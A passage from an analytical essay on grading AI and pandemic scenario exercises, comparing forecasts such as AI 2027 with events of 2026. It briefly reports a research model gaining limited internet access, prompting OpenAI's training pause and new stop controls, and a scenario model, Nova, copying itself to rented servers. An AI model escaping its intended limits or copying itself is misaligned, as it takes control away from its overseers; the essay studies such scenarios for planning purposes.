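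Mengesha and colleagues write that the failure to anticipate spread without symptoms made the response ineffective. That seems too strong, given what did carry over, and it puts too much blame on the choice of shock. In February 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, in a smaller exercise called Alice. Participants asked for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been exposed. So four years before the pandemic, Britain had practised with a closer relative of the real disease and raised one of the right questions. The government had not acted on some of the main lessons of Cygnus either, and a better choice of virus would not have corrected that.

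An official review later recommended that the government prepare for a wider range of scenarios and consider more closely how risks affect one another. By 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the government was assessing all 23 of its national response capabilities, and a separate team challenged the results for the first time. The government made these changes only after a real pandemic and two exercises.

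### Grading AI scenarios

AI scenarios are recent, but several are old enough to check against later events. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that most stories are written backwards from a chosen ending, whereas reality moves forwards, so he asked what would plausibly follow from each year before writing the next.

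*evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 entirely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share that was entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after consulting Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues.

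Some predictions were hard to grade because they were vague. Kokotajlo predicted that AI hype would begin to fade in 2024 as high expectations went unmet. The grader thought this was one of the worst predictions, but a reader commented that it seemed completely right. Such a prediction can be judged right or wrong depending on whose enthusiasm one measures.

The grader had the impression that the technical predictions did better than those about society. Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, is consistent with this. Kokotajlo had foreseen that developers would let models run for longer and combine several of them into what he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's systems of AI agents. He had expected large amounts of AI propaganda and an internet so divided that rival political groups would use separate technology. He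 told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he remained unsure how much hidden influence AI has. He also thought he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

This difference matters to designers because most shocks depend on how people react. Someone can predict a model's abilities from trends in computing and still be wrong about whether voters, courts or political parties will respond to those abilities. But 35 predictions by one person are weak evidence for a general rule, and social predictions may be harder to grade.

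Kokotajlo told Collier that the story was his best guess at a plausible continuation, and that he had not been confident every part would happen. This is a reasonable defence against criticism of individual errors, but the story's general direction and pace can still be judged, since they were part of the guess. The AI Futures Project accepts that *AI 2027* can be judged this way, and says it deliberately filled the scenario with concrete predictions that could prove false.

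In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario. It concluded that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The race between American companies was closer than expected, with the leader ahead by at most two months instead of three to nine.

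The figure of 65% depends on several choices. The group averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it did not want them to dominate the result. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The figure also depends on which prediction is used for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete reliably. Progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

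Other graders' verdicts sound quite different. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that reality was only about a month behind the story, because the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The story was published in early April, so five months of predicted events took about six months, a pace of roughly 83%. Both figures describe the same delay, but "one month behind" sounds much more impressive.

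*ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by an independent observer in Hamburg, tracks 53 predictions from the story. It classes 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, 61% if the nine not yet testable are excluded, and 87% if the 13 emerging ones are excluded too. Readers therefore need to know which predictions a grader has counted.

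According to the tracker, several dangers arrived before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In *AI 2027*, a model reaches that level in early 2027, about a year later than in reality. A designer who waits for AI to reach some general level of ability before including a particular danger may include it too late.

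People who disagreed with the forecast have also had to revise their views. FutureSearch (2026), a group of forecasters who had studied the scenario's models and expected slower progress, found a year later that many of the specific predictions were close to reality. The scenario's main writers had moved towards FutureSearch's slower timetable during 2025, but two of them moved back in early 2026. Someone grading the scenario in December 2025 might have judged much the same story more harshly than someone grading it four months later.

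Nearly all these gradings check the baseline (benchmark scores, revenue and computing power), not the shocks. One of the main shocks in *AI 2027*, the theft of the leading company's model, happens in the part of the story set in 2027. Even a perfect score on revenue would not show whether theft was a good choice of shock. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and there are even fewer for shocks.

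Writing a scenario can also improve the questions people ask, a benefit that grading its predictions would not measure. Kokotajlo told Collier that he did not think about how chatbots would learn to describe their own feelings and place in the world until his story reached that point. Companies have since had to decide what their models should say about this, and they have chosen differently. This is a small example of learning success, though it relies on his own recollection.

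### Three events of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a first, rough check of the shocks chosen for earlier exercises and scenarios. This comparison needs a matching rule set in advance. Under the rule used here, an earlier exercise or scenario fully matches a real event if it contains the same mechanism and forces a similar decision, and partly matches if it does only one of these. Names, dates and the size of the damage don't matter.

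*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. AI systems also settled several famous mathematical questions. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

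The earlier events in the table come from the free-form games, Intelligence Rising and the five CFG scenarios, whose recurring shocks were compared above.

| Event of 2026 | Closest earlier shock | Match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after a model gains limited internet access | CFG's model Nova copies itself to rented servers | Partial. A model gets beyond its intended limits, but the story turns on shutting down the copies and on how governments respond |
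| Voters reject data centres | CFG's protests, and millions of people who avoid AI | Partial. The public resists, but CFG's protesters reject the technology, while the voters restricted building near their homes |
| AI settles famous mathematical questions | None among the recurring events | None |

By this rule, two of the three events have partial matches and the third has no match. If the rule were looser, so that "the public turns against AI" and "AI advances quickly" were enough, all three would match. If the earlier scenario also had to name the right company and month, none would match even partially.

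Later events only partly matched Intelligence Rising, in which no team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. OpenAI voluntarily paused training for 11 days, although this was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead at the end of a race. Exercises that offer only a choice between full speed and a complete halt would miss short pauses like this one. A designer could instead ask participants what evidence they would need before letting training resume.

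The votes suggest a different gap. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company could make its models much safer without addressing any of these concerns. Forecasters came closer to this event than the exercises did. The State of AI Report had predicted an American backlash against data centres, but rated its prediction only partly correct because it had also expected the backlash to affect the results of the 2026 elections. Whether the ballot measures would make the prediction fully correct depends on whether "election results" includes votes on local questions or only on candidates.

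Perhaps the proofs are missing from the recurring events because they are welcome, or because scenario writers regard such progress as part of the baseline. But they would shock a government that expected original research to remain a human task for another decade. It might have to change how it funds universities, or revise how soon it expects AI to speed up the development of weapons and medicines. Exercises that include only bad news give officials no practice in making such changes.

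Hindsight affects this comparison. The three events are included because they became well known, and nobody can read the CFG scenarios as a reader in April 2025 would have. Anyone who knows about OpenAI's pause will notice the model that escapes and overlook the rest. Choosing other events would also change the result. For example, the software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview would add an event whose mechanism closely matches one in *AI 2027*. A full count would also have to include the shocks that have not happened, such as the invasion of Taiwan. The choice of countries in Polyscene's hindcast raised the same problem of hindsight.

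A control would show how much of the apparent success comes from generous matching. Someone could write short descriptions of ten events that happened in 2026 and ten invented events that are equally credible. Judges who had not followed AI news would compare all 20 with scenarios from 2025, without knowing which were real. If they found matches for seven of the real events and six of the invented ones, there would be almost no evidence of foresight. Matches for seven real events and only one invented event would be much stronger evidence.

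Designers can also set their conditions before the outcome is known. *hurtling through 2026* gave a 20% chance that an AI agent would play the game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice, provided that it used general-purpose software and had not trained on guides to the game. Because of these conditions, the forecaster later had a reason not to count a project whose software had been built for that kind of game. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another well-known AI scenario, leaves claims open until their deadlines pass and does not count AI revenue as a success despite favourable headlines. For each shock, a designer could write down what would count as the event, what consequences it should have and which decision it is meant to improve.

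Nobody has yet checked the last item on that note for an AI exercise. After its pause, OpenAI began to run frontier training without live internet access and set up a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If the company had rehearsed a similar incident earlier, its dated records would show whether anyone had proposed these measures, and whether the company had adopted or rejected them before a real model got online.
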